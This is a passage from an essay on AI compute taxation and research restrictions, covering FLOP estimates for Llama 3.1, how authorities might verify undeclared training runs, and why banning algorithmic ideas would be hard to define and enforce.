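Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. At 40% of top speed, those chips would take about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the 6-FLOP rule gives for this model. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of $2.6 million in tax. But according to Erben and colleagues, estimates from chip records and from a model's design can differ by a factor of two. They suggest averaging the estimates for regulation, but a gap that large would lead to constant disputes over tax.

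Chip records do not show what the computation was for, so a tax authority that taxed only training would need details of each developer's methods, which companies guard closely. Taxing all AI compute would remove the need for those details, which is the strongest practical argument for the broader base.

Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the necessary data, and governments could require these companies to identify large customers, as banks must. A developer could still split its work among several providers. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images, energy records and protection for whistleblowers as ways to find undeclared training runs. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU could not check most of them without help from other governments.

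### Ideas need little computation

None of these measurements would count the thinking that leads a researcher to a better method. A broad compute levy would tax the experiments that test an idea, but Barnett found that nine of the 36 innovations he studied needed almost no FLOP. Every compute base therefore leaves developers free to benefit from better methods, and most give them an incentive to do so.

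Some people would restrict the research itself, as in the international agreement that Barnett analyses. A restriction could be useful without stopping every researcher, because slower progress would keep dangerous training runs large enough to detect for longer.

The first difficulty is deciding what to forbid. FlashAttention made the same mathematics run faster, so a treaty that covered it could also cover much ordinary software engineering. Erben and colleagues note that safety techniques can also make models more capable, and that safety and capabilities research are often hard to tell apart. A ban broad enough to be effective could stop research that makes AI safer, but an exemption for safety research would let developers label their other research as safety work.

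Enforcement would be harder still, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre but would have to read researchers' papers, messages and code to find a forbidden idea. This would seriously restrict free inquiry, and a government that wanted to cheat could do the work in secret with a small team. Limiting the compute available for research would be less intrusive and easier to check, although Barnett's study suggests such limits would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

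Automation may narrow this gap. When AI systems propose and test new methods, that work runs on chips, so a tax on all AI compute would cover it.
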